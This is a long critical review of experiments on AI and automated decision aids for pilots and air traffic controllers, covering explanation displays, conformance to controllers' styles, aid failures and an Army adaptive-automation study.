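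Both scenarios recreated mountain accidents with a fully loaded light aircraft at Telluride, Colorado, in 39°C heat. In the first, the engine did not produce full power, and the only clue was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The safe response was to abandon the take-off. In the second, the engine worked, but the pilot had to pick the safer runway, keep the flaps up and climb above the mountains without stalling. Pilots had up to two attempts at the second scenario.

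| Outcome | Language model available | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the take-off with a weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed safely over the mountains | 36% | 100% |

The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The control group had 11 pilots, and even if the 80% represented only four pilots out of five, chance would produce such a gap about three times in a thousand. The cause is less clear. Nine of the 11 control pilots did not use the language model at all in the second scenario, so the share of people who used the information, a term in the earlier formula, was less than one in five. Many had found the model frustratingly wordy. The experiment therefore mostly compared timely alerts with an assistant that pilots ignored.

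The two pilots who consulted the model in the second scenario got a wrong answer about the flaps. Many training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and the model wrongly applied this to an aircraft that needed them up. Both pilots crashed. Arnold and colleagues say the answer worsened the aircraft's performance, contributed to the crashes, and reassured a pilot who had been right to have doubts.

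The mechanism is plausible, but two cases are too few to show that the pilots would have survived without the model. Five of the nine who didn't use it also crashed, and most pilots already held the same wrong belief about flaps. If using the model had made no difference, there would have been a 38% chance that both pilots who used it were among the seven who crashed. Claude 3 Opus was several generations old by late 2026, so its mistake is poor evidence of how often a current model would make one. The pilots' reluctance to hold a conversation during a difficult take-off is more likely to persist with newer models.

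Similar caution applies to LISA's success. Its designers used accident reports to build it, then tested it on recreated accidents whose hazards its warnings directly covered. Arnold and colleagues report no false or misleading alerts from LISA, so their experiment can't show how many pilots would have followed one.

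## Heat maps and storyboards for air traffic conflict resolution

Controllers do most of their work on one radar screen, where an explanation may cover up the traffic, whereas a pilot choosing a diversion airport can look at a separate tablet. In 2022, researchers on the European project ARTIMATION tested two such explanations, a heat map and a storyboard, with controllers and trainees in Toulouse. An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts, and participants saw each solution either alone or with one of the explanations. All the experienced controllers preferred to see the solution alone, mainly because they felt they could decide faster that way. But the researchers did not report how fast anyone decided, or test whether the explanations helped people catch bad advice.

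### How the algorithm finds a solution

The software that controllers now use for aircraft at cruising altitude can point out a conflict, but controllers must solve it themselves. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe an aid that also proposes a solution. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate plans in a way loosely modelled on natural selection.

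Each plan contains a path for every aircraft in the conflict, some with extra turns and others unchanged. The algorithm scores a plan by how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best plans, plus a few worse ones so that the search doesn't narrow too early. It then makes new plans by slightly altering old ones or combining parts of two. For example, it might join one plan's left turn for the first aircraft to another plan's unchanged path for the second. It scores the new plans and repeats the process many times.

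The algorithm picks the plan with the highest score, so there is no chain of reasoning to show the controller. The designers built their explanations largely from the other plans it had tried.

Because the scoring counts each instruction against a plan, the algorithm tends to move few aircraft. Experienced controllers in the experiment said they would sometimes move several instead, so that no single flight had to go too far out of its way.

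### Three ways to show the same answer

| Display | What the controller saw |
|---|---|
| Bare solution (the project's "black box") | The new paths, the instructions in order, and how close the aircraft would come |
| Heat map | The same, plus green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts |
| Storyboard | Pictures of the solution unfolding step by step, sometimes a less efficient alternative, and a "limit solution" for a controller who does not act at once |

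The bare solution is more transparent than its name suggests. In the three-level transparency model, its instructions are the "what" and the predicted distance is part of the "what next". The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of adding the "why", which the model's designers thought an operator might do without when a decision is urgent.

To make the heat map, the software blurs each path the algorithm tried and adds the blurred paths together. Green marks changes of path that keep aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red marks those that bring them closer. A controller can use the map to see whether an aircraft could turn the other way, or how long it could wait before turning. In one example, two aircraft had to turn left, while a third could turn left or carry on.

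The map is easy to misread, however. Where green and red areas overlap, an aircraft can pass through safely only if another one turns far enough, and a controller who looked only at the green could miss that condition. Airspace without colour may also be safe, since a genetic algorithm concentrates on promising plans and may never have tried a path there. The map is therefore least informative when the controller has an idea that the algorithm has not tried.

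The storyboard's limit solution could be valuable under time pressure because it shows what the controller would have to do after a delay, which gives some idea of how long the decision can wait. But the controller has to read several pictures to get that information.

### The experiment

Eleven of the 21 participants were experts and ten were students. The abstract of Hurter and colleagues' paper reverses these numbers, but the methods section and later papers on the project report 11 experts. The experts had an average of 15 years' experience. Seven were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. The students were about to leave training for their first control centre.

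Most participants were staff and students of ENAC, the French civil aviation school, and the rest came from the researchers' own contacts, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project. ENAC researchers also helped build the aid. If anything, these ties should have made participants more generous towards it, which makes the experts' criticisms more believable.

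For each conflict, participants first watched a 45-second video of the traffic. They then saw the algorithm's solution in one of the three displays for up to 60 seconds, and could move on after 30. They then drew the solution they would use and answered questions. Each participant saw three conflicts with each display, the first for practice. The researchers varied the order of the displays and made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic.

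Participants had to look at every solution for at least 30 seconds, so someone who understood the bare version in five seconds could not act on it any sooner. The traffic video had also ended by then, so no aircraft were getting closer and no pilots were calling on the radio. One expert remarked that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool." That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests how far the task was from a busy shift.

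The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice. The drawings could have shown how closely participants followed the algorithm, but Hurter and colleagues report only questionnaires, interviews and brain recordings. The minimum viewing time makes it likely that participants looked at the explanations, an assurance many experiments lack, but without eye tracking nobody knows which parts they looked at.

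### Explanations that did not explain

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) gives average ratings from the first nine experts on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Bare | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
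| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The third and fourth rows are the strongest evidence against the explanations. Experts rated their understanding of the reason for a solution no higher with a heat map or a storyboard than with neither, and in hard conflicts the three average ratings were identical. Perhaps experienced controllers can already see why a turn solves a conflict, or these experts needed more practice reading the displays. The ratings also don't show whether the displays helped experts spot bad plans, since a person can feel no better informed and still be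 better at spotting them, or the reverse.

The 2022 paper concludes that more explanation increased trust and situation awareness without making decisions less efficient. The evidence is very weak. Across nine people, confidence ratings for the heat map and the bare solution differed by a total of three points, and the largest gap in situation awareness was two points. The paper reports no measure of decision efficiency. Among all 21 participants, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

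The results for the full sample favoured the bare solution, but mostly because of the experts:

| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding (bare, heat map, storyboard) | 4.0, 3.5, 3.2 | 4.4, 4.1, 3.7 |
| Acceptability | Bare rated above heat map (p = 0.021) and storyboard (p = 0.002) | No significant difference |
| Usability | Bare rated above storyboard (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
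| Display they would choose | Bare: 11 of 11 | Bare: 6; heat map: 3; storyboard: 1 |

In the whole sample, participants understood the bare solution significantly better than the storyboard (p = 0.030), but the differences in understanding were not significant among the experts alone.

In interviews, the experts called the bare solution straightforward and similar to tools they already knew. Familiarity may explain part of their preference, since a short briefing can't make a new display as easy to read as one like those they have used for years. But the preference still matters, because controllers in a real control centre would also be unfamiliar with the new display when it was introduced.

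### Experts and students

Students rated the tool higher than experts did for acceptability, usability, trust (p = 0.009) and likely effect on their work. Many found the heat map attractive and liked working out their own solution from it instead of following a single recommendation, but most would still choose the bare version for future use.

Students also agreed with the algorithm's solutions more often than experts did, especially when they had the heat map. The size of the gap is unknown, because the published sentence breaks off after giving the students' figure as 90, presumably a percentage. ARTIMATION (2022) deposited the full validation report in an online archive, but it is available only on request.

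The interviews suggest a reason for the difference. Experts treated their own plan as the standard that the algorithm's plan had to beat. Students gave both plans equal weight and were more likely to doubt their own when the two differed.

The students' readiness to agree with the aid and the experts' reluctance could each be dangerous, depending on how often the aid has the better plan when it and the user disagree. Without that figure, it's unclear whether the students relied on the aid too much or the experts too little.

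Conflict resolution also differs from diagnosing ice on a wing, because several solutions may be safe. An expert who rejects a good plan for an equally good one loses little except the time spent reading the first. One expert worried that he might be unable to recover quickly if he accepted a plan that was not his own and something went wrong, so he saw refusing the aid's plan as a way to keep control of the situation. Other experiments have directly tested how closely an aid should imitate a controller's own style.

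### What the brain recordings add

The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity through eight scalp electrodes. They used the recordings to calculate an "approach-withdrawal" index, which compares activity at the front left and front right of the brain. According to the theory, relatively more activity on the left goes with being drawn to something, and relatively more on the right goes with wanting to avoid it.

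The experts' brain activity index was higher with the storyboard than with the bare solution (p = 0.088), which conflicts with their much lower acceptability ratings for the storyboard. The students' index was highest with the heat map (p = 0.07 against the storyboard and 0.1 against the bare solution). None of these differences was significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captured an instinctive reaction, while the questionnaires reflected habit and longer thought about how the display would work in practice. That is possible, but the storyboard might also have attracted interest because it was new. Even if the experts liked it at first sight, their considered view that it takes too long to read is a better guide to whether they could use it at work.

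In a second analysis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared workload with the bare solution and with the heat map, leaving out the storyboard. Workload was estimated from theta brain waves at the front of the head, which tend to increase with mental effort, and alpha waves farther back, which tend to decrease. Estimated workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and the effect was about the same for experts and students.

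This is the project's best evidence for explanations, since many controllers had predicted that explanations would increase their workload. The choice of display accounts for only 1.6% of the total variation in the workload estimates, but most of that variation comes from differences between people. The display accounts for about 22% of the variation within individuals.

Cartocci and colleagues think the heat map made the algorithm's solution easier to grasp. But lower effort could also mean that people checked the solution less carefully because the picture looked convincing. The drop in checking with NASA's planner has the same two possible explanations, and only a test that includes some wrong solutions could tell them apart. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could speed up decisions and reduce errors, but they acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors.

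They also report, contradicting the earlier paper, that participants were significantly more willing to use the aid with the heat map than without it (p = 0.048). This measure combines two questions, on whether participants liked the interface and whether they would like to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found the bare solution significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033). If both results come from the same answers, they can't both be right. The earlier result seems more likely to be right, because it fits the nine experts' averages and the preferences participants gave in interviews. The contradiction is also a reason to treat the workload result cautiously until someone replicates it.

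### Clutter and tunnelled attention

The researchers measured only a few possible costs of the explanations: lower ratings for usability and understanding, and higher workload, although the workload estimate favoured the heat map. The more serious costs are predictions that controllers made in the interviews.

Controllers worried most about clutter from the heat map. Its large patches of colour over the radar picture could hide other information and make it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. They said the bare solution left the rest of the screen readable. They also objected to the red areas, because red on a radar screen means the controller must act immediately, while on the heat map it could mark a path that nobody intended to use. Pilots in the Munich diversion study had similar trouble with red highlights.

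A heat map over live traffic could make the clutter term in the earlier formula unusually large. Controllers thought the storyboard would need a second screen or an augmented-reality overlay. A second screen would keep the radar clear, but controllers would have to look away from the traffic to read it.

Controllers also feared that studying an explanation could cause cognitive tunnelling, in which a person focuses so hard on one problem that they miss others. The experiment could not detect this because participants had only one conflict to solve and no other traffic to manage. A better test would keep the traffic moving while participants read the explanation, let a second conflict develop elsewhere on the screen, and measure how long they took to notice it. If the second conflict sometimes began under a coloured area, the researchers could also measure the effect of clutter.

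Four of the first nine experts interviewed saw no use for the aid in conflicts between two aircraft, which they could easily solve themselves. They thought a solution without an explanation might help with three or more aircraft, and said they would be more willing to accept the aid's advice when they were busy. But participants generally considered the explanations less useful in complex conflicts, because there was more to read and less time to read it. Controllers may therefore rely on the aid most when they are least able to check it, as busy pilots did in the icing experiment.

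Hurter and colleagues recommend omitting explanations when a controller has very little time to decide. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, similarly suggest reserving transparency for work without tight time limits, such as planning, and many of the participants saw more use for explanations in training. This advice is sensible for these displays, because experts disliked them, felt they learned little from them and expected them to get in the way. But it rests on what controllers expected to happen under time pressure, since the experiment did not compare short and long deadlines.

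It also does not establish how a busy controller would catch a bad solution. Some participants warned that once controllers trusted such a tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking them. When a solution is shown without an explanation, the most useful figure for a quick check is the predicted distance between the aircraft, but that figure will be wrong if the tool has the wrong speed for one of them.

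## Conflict advice: matching the controller's style and showing the evidence

The experienced controllers who tried heat maps and storyboards judged the algorithm's plan against their own. Controllers may therefore accept advice because it resembles what they would have done, whether or not a display explains it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, distinguish between controllers who reject an aid because they cannot tell what it is doing and why, and those who reject it because they prefer to solve the problem another way. An explanation can help the first group, but it may only make the second group's disagreement clearer.

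### Replaying a controller's own solution

Conformance is how closely an aid's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. Testing its effect requires an aid that solves conflicts just as a particular controller does, which is hard to build. A European project called MUFASA avoided this problem by faking the aid. Controllers first solved conflicts by hand. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised, with advice that seemed to come from a machine. Some of this advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some followed a different approach.

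*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own style. But they rejected about 25% of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, gives the exact count as 61 of 256, or 23.8%.

If controllers reject a quarter of their own replayed solutions, a similar rejection rate for a real aid doesn't show that they distrust machines or need better explanations. The replays show that controllers reject fewer workable plans when the advice is familiar, but not whether they would catch a bad plan, which trust calibration also requires.

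In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why controllers had rejected the advice, using 14 Swedish participants. They considered whether controllers are inconsistent, whether they are biased against machines, and whether the display had hidden the reasons for the advice.

To measure consistency, the researchers had each participant solve the same two-aircraft conflict four times. Every participant repeated some pattern at least three times, but the pattern depended on which solutions were counted as the same. Turning aircraft A behind B produces the same arrangement as turning B in front of A, although the controller instructs a different aircraft. Seven participants consistently sent A behind B, but when asked afterwards, nobody said they would prefer that arrangement, and four preferred the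 opposite. An aid could therefore copy one feature of a controller's style and miss the one the controller cares about.

To look for bias, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, too many for acceptance rates to reveal a difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two participants said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate may not mean that controllers thought the advice was good.

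### Two displays for nine trainees

The other nine participants were trainees just starting on-the-job training. Their trials tested whether a clearer display would make advice more acceptable. Both versions of the display used a solution space diagram, a ring around the selected aircraft that marks which headings and speeds would cause a conflict. The "heading band" version marked the unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and trainees had to scroll to see other speeds. The "triangle" version showed all speeds at once, with a triangular no-go zone for each nearby aircraft, so it was easier to see which aircraft was causing the problem.

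Each trainee received one matching and one non-matching advisory with each display. The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 matching advisories and 12 of the 18 non-matching ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of display made no difference to acceptance. Response times did not differ significantly either, though the median for non-matching advice was 10.2 seconds with the heading band and 13.3 seconds with the triangles.

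The trainees preferred the triangles. They felt the triangles made the reasons for the advice much easier to understand and somewhat reduced their workload, although they found them more cluttered. The better understanding they reported did not change which advice they accepted. However, the researchers had told them that every advisory would resolve the conflict, so they had little reason to check whether it was safe. The triangles also showed which turns were safe, but not why the aid recommended one safe turn over another.

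### Personal, group and optimised advice

The later MAHALO project varied the source of the advice and the amount of explanation together, using working controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) describes the 2022 experiments, in which 34 controllers took part. The analysis excluded two because of data errors, leaving 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 17.

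Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a heading change whenever it found a conflict. The advice came from three sources:

| Advice | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Personal | From patterns in the controller's own earlier solutions |
| Group | From a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions |
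| Optimised | From a learning program that tried to keep aircraft apart with little detour, without using controllers' solutions |

Controllers saw each kind of advice as a plain line showing the new heading, as the line with a solution space diagram, or as the line and diagram with a text explanation. The text included the planned distance between the aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering two conflicts with nine combinations of advice and display.

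The project aimed to produce personal advice with a trained model, but six examples of each conflict were too few for the neural network to learn a controller's habits reliably. The researchers instead constructed the advice from whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright and deal with the other aircraft.

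| Conflict | Advice usually accepted unchanged | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, B | No significant difference | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, A | Personal | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group |

The source of the advice affected response time and workload, but each in only one of the four conflicts. In Sweden A, controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice (p = 0.003). In Italy B, workload ratings rose as the advice moved further from the controller's own style (p = 0.044).

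The two countries' results differ partly because "optimised" meant different things. In Italy, the optimised advice came 20 seconds into the run and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees that would keep the aircraft roughly 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5 miles. Controllers in Italy A rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice, which reflects how poorly the personal advice captured their style more than it reflects the value of conformance.

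The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect. In Italy B, as the display showed more, controllers agreed more with group advice but less with personal and optimised advice. Responses tended to be worse with more explanation, contrary to what Westin and colleagues had expected.

### Explanations that expose a difference

Westin and colleagues suspected that the explanations helped controllers notice when the aid's safety margin differed from their own. They split each group in half by how close the controllers' usual separation distance was to the target used in the optimised advice. In Italy B, which had the full text explanation, the half with similar preferences typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. In Sweden B, the medians were 1.05 miles for the half with similar preferences and 3.24 miles for the other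 half.

This suggests that controllers did use the explanation, at least when it gave a number they could compare with their own preference. Some then used it to change the advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they accept less of the advice.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allow 84 comparisons between the two halves, and chance alone would make about four of them significant. The researchers found 11, but many of the measures overlap, and one of the differences went the opposite way. All the optimised advice aimed for more than the usual minimum separation of 5 miles, so controllers who changed it were mostly replacing one safe margin with another, not correcting errors.

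In another paper from the project, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) go further and conclude that personalised advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefits. They write that "as long as the system is doing the right thing ..." But a controller has to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, and MAHALO included no deliberately wrong advice to test whether controllers could do this.

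An aid that copies a controller's style may also copy the controller's mistakes. If a controller and an aid each choose an unsafe plan in 2% of conflicts, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only one conflict in 2,500. When only one is wrong, their disagreement gives the controller a reason to look again. An aid that copies the controller perfectly makes the same mistakes, so the two never disagree. Personalisation therefore gains acceptance partly by removing disagreements that could have exposed a mistake.

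Westin and colleagues acknowledged this danger in the 2015 paper. They suggested that a new aid might start by imitating the controller and gradually offer better solutions of its own as trust grew. But, as with the German airport assistant, trust gained from familiar solutions would be little evidence that the unfamiliar ones are safe. The researchers also noted that personalised advice could make it harder for a colleague taking over the position to understand the traffic plan.

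### When the aid first fails

The conformance experiments tested whether controllers would accept workable advice. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested what happened when an aid that proposed resolutions failed. They compared using the aid with resolving conflicts by hand, and examined the effect of adding a vertical situation display.

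A vertical situation display shows traffic from the side, so a controller can see climbs, descents and height differences. On an ordinary radar screen, height appears only as a number beside each aircraft. The side view gives the controller evidence for checking the aid's solution, but it doesn't explain how the aid chose it.

The aid improved conflict resolution performance by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with working by hand. The vertical display also reduced workload and improved situation awareness. Performance dropped when the aid first failed, but the awareness controllers had gained from the display offset the loss by 30%.

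An aid's first failure is an especially valuable test because people have got used to the aid working. It is also hard to measure precisely because each participant can experience it only once.

The timing of the benefit suggests that the display may have helped controllers keep track of the traffic before the failure, so they did not have to build up the whole picture afterward. Pilots in the icing experiment may have used the confidence trend in a similar way.

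A 30% offset still leaves most of the loss. Suppose the aid adds 13.7 points to performance when it works and subtracts 40 when it fails. It would improve average performance if it failed in fewer than about 26% of conflicts. If the display cut the loss to 28 points, that limit would rise to about 33%. The 40-point figure is invented, and average performance is a poor guide when one failure could cause a collision. Trapsilawati and colleagues recommend combining the aid with the display even if the aid is imperfect, but how often and how badly it fails must matter.

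The benefit probably also depends on the kind of failure. A side view should quickly expose a plan to climb one aircraft through another's altitude, but it would be less useful if the aid turned an aircraft towards traffic at the same altitude.

### An aid that left workload unchanged

An American study of a similar aid found no reduction in workload. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), 12 controllers managed simulated high-altitude traffic near Kansas City. In each 50-minute run, traffic grew from 30% to 150% of the level at which supervisors are normally warned that a sector may be too busy. Controllers worked without the aid, with it on the assistant controller's screen only, or with it on both the assistant's and the radar controller's screens.

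The aid reduced the number of short-term conflict alerts, which suggests that controllers were resolving problems earlier. It did not significantly change workload ratings or the time and distance that aircraft flew. All 12 controllers rated it as useful, though some said it was less useful when they were very busy. Most thought it showed too much information and took too many steps to use.

Several differences could explain why workload fell by almost half in one study and not at all in the other. Trapsilawati and colleagues compared their aid with manual work, whereas the American controllers already had software for finding conflicts and testing solutions. The American aid also offered a solution only once the controller began entering an instruction, when the controller may already have done much of the thinking. All the controllers said they had received too little training. Hah and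 colleagues noticed workload falling faster from day to day with the aid and assumed a longer experiment would have shown a benefit, but did not test this.

The American aid also gave some bad advice, which the experimenters apparently did not intend. Aircraft flying in opposite directions normally use different altitudes, but the aid sometimes recommended an altitude meant for traffic going the other way. The controllers ignored these recommendations and chose another altitude, which took extra time.

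The controllers needed no explanation to catch this error because the advice broke a rule that every controller knows. But an instruction based on a wrong aircraft speed could look normal. The extra time also shows that bad advice can slow controllers down even when they reject it.

### When controllers want reasons

In 2025, researchers in Singapore interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about when they would want an explanation. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector at peak time while an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. They then considered 11 reasons for wanting to know more.

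| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Seeing different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1 of 8, and only on request |

Controllers most often wanted explanations for reports and supervisors, but they ranked these among the least important of the 11 goals. They generally ranked checking that the advice was safe as the most important. The number of people who want an explanation for a goal is therefore a poor guide to where explanations would help most.

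Cocchioni and colleagues argue that explanations are most valuable when the controller disagrees with the system and doesn't understand it. The interviews only partly support this, since just half the controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed. One said there was no need for a reason after rejecting the advice. Another thought an explanation could completely change the decision, for instance if the AI had noticed something the controller had missed.

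Both views make sense. If both plans are safe, reading the explanation mostly takes up time. The explanation is valuable when the disagreement might mean the controller's plan is unsafe. The controller can't always tell which case applies, so the most useful explanation would start with any aircraft that makes the controller's plan dangerous.

However, explaining only disagreements has a serious weakness, because the controller and the aid will also agree when both have missed the same aircraft. Hardly anyone in the interviews wanted an explanation when they agreed with the aid. General evidence about the traffic, such as the vertical display, could still reveal the mistake because controllers can see it without asking for an explanation.

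Five of the eight also thought explanations unnecessary when they were unsure whether to trust the system. One pointed out that a person who distrusts the AI will probably distrust its explanation too. These are opinions about an imaginary aid, so they can't show what controllers would read during a real conflict.

### Showing which aircraft matter and which turns are safe

In a British project described in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two working AI agents managing a simulated sector. Hawk followed rules and chose one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculated plans for several aircraft together. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent identified as relevant to its decision and showed Falcon's plans.

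The highlights helped controllers find the source of a disagreement. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and judged Hawk too cautious. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft they would have returned to its own navigation. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret.

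Explanations didn't guarantee trust. Procter and colleagues found that controllers could understand an agent and see that it was safe, but still not trust it if its work fell below their professional standards. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were only observing the traffic, so they didn't have to make decisions while studying the display.

Solution space displays offer another way to handle disagreement, by letting controllers check their own plan as well as the machine's. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht control centre began using one in 2024. That display shows controllers which options would cause a conflict and leaves the choice to them.

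Zou and colleagues have built a route-finding algorithm around the same idea. It is designed to map the safe options before choosing among them, unlike the genetic algorithm behind the Toulouse heat maps. It finds the points an aircraft can reach without a conflict, then links safe legs into a route with as little delay and as few turns as possible. In tests on a Dutch sector, the fastest version found a path in an average of 3.69 milliseconds, so controllers could try alternatives without a noticeable wait.

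A controller who disagreed with the advice could then look for their preferred turn on the map. If it lay in a no-go zone, they would have good reason to reconsider. If it was safe, they could use it without studying why the algorithm suggested another route. This would take less reading than a written argument for the algorithm's suggestion, though the controller would still have to interpret the zones.

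It remains untested whether the display helps controllers abandon an unsafe plan of their own. MAHALO found no overall benefit from adding a solution space diagram to its advice, but it mainly measured how controllers responded to workable advice. Zou and colleagues did not test their algorithm's interpretability with users. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents another agent with a visual display, and leaves to future studies how much information controllers need and how they should override the agent's suggestions.

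## Army aviators: a test in which transparency raised workload

Controllers in the conflict-advice experiments stayed in charge of the traffic and could usually change the aid's plan. Adaptive automation goes further by taking over some of a person's tasks when it calculates that they have too much to do, then handing them back later. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether it helps pilots to see why such a system acts. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) concludes that the explanation raised workload and that designers should normally leave it out. However, most of the averages in the report contradict this conclusion, probably because the researchers misread the sign of some scores.

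### Four tasks at once

Twenty-four qualified Army pilots took part, with an average of 2,590 flying hours. Each completed four ten-minute runs on a desktop simulator, doing four tasks at the same time:

| Task | What the pilot had to do |
|---|---|
| System monitoring | Press the matching joystick button within five seconds when one of four lights came on |
| Communications | Listen for a call sign and set the radio as instructed, ignoring messages for other aircraft |
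| Tracking | Use the joystick to keep a drifting circle on a square |
| Resource management | Switch pumps on and off to keep two draining fuel tanks near a target level |

Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe the simulator as "aviation-like" and easy for non-pilots to learn. Its tasks resemble parts of a pilot's job, but participants do not fly an aircraft.

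The aid could take over any of the four tasks. It estimated workload with the computer model IMPRINT, which scored each of 192 combinations of task demands. When the workload score passed an upper limit, the aid picked the task whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back. The aid did not measure the pilot's state. It could forecast demand because it had the schedule of events for the run. The researchers set the aid to perform at about 80% on most tasks and 85% on tracking, similar to a beginner's performance or slightly better.

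With voluntary handovers, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task and green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot could ignore the suggestion. With forced handovers, the system made the change and the pilot could not undo it. Only the voluntary version is strictly a decision aid. Each pilot used both kinds of handover with both a transparent and an opaque display.

### What the panel showed

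The transparent display had an extra panel on the right of the screen that plotted the model's estimate of the pilot's workload and marked the limits at which the aid would add or remove automation. The panel also had settings that let the pilot partly change how the aid made its decisions.

The opaque display left out the whole panel. Pilots still had the automation switches in the lower left corner, so they could see what the aid was doing or suggesting, but not why.

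The experiment therefore tested an explanation of when automation takes over. The panel did not explain how the aid did a task, so it could not have shown that the aid had chosen the wrong radio channel. Because of the settings, pilots with the panel also had more control as well as more information.

### The reported rise in workload

The researchers combined ten measures of workload and found a significant effect of transparency (p = .002, η² = .35). Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in a measure that a factor accounts for, here after setting aside stable differences between pilots and the effects of the other factor. A value of .35 is large, but it does not show whether workload rose or fell, or by what percentage.

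Eight of the ten measures are below. Higher task scores and multitasking coefficients mean better performance, so Vogl and colleagues print both with minus signs to make a higher number always mean more workload.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rated after the run (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
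| Workload rated during the run (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Increase in pupil size | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Multitasking coefficient | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| System monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Tracking score | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Communications score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Resource management score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Only multitasking and system monitoring differed significantly between the two displays, and both were better with the panel. System monitoring improved by 2.3 points. If that gain came entirely from faster reactions, pilots pressed the button about a tenth of a second sooner. They felt about equally busy with either display. Pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, widened less with the panel, but the difference was not significant.

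The researchers also report a significant interaction between display and handover (p = .006, η² = .29), although no single measure showed one. They identify the transparent display with voluntary handovers as the version that raised workload, but pilots rated workload lowest with that version after the run.

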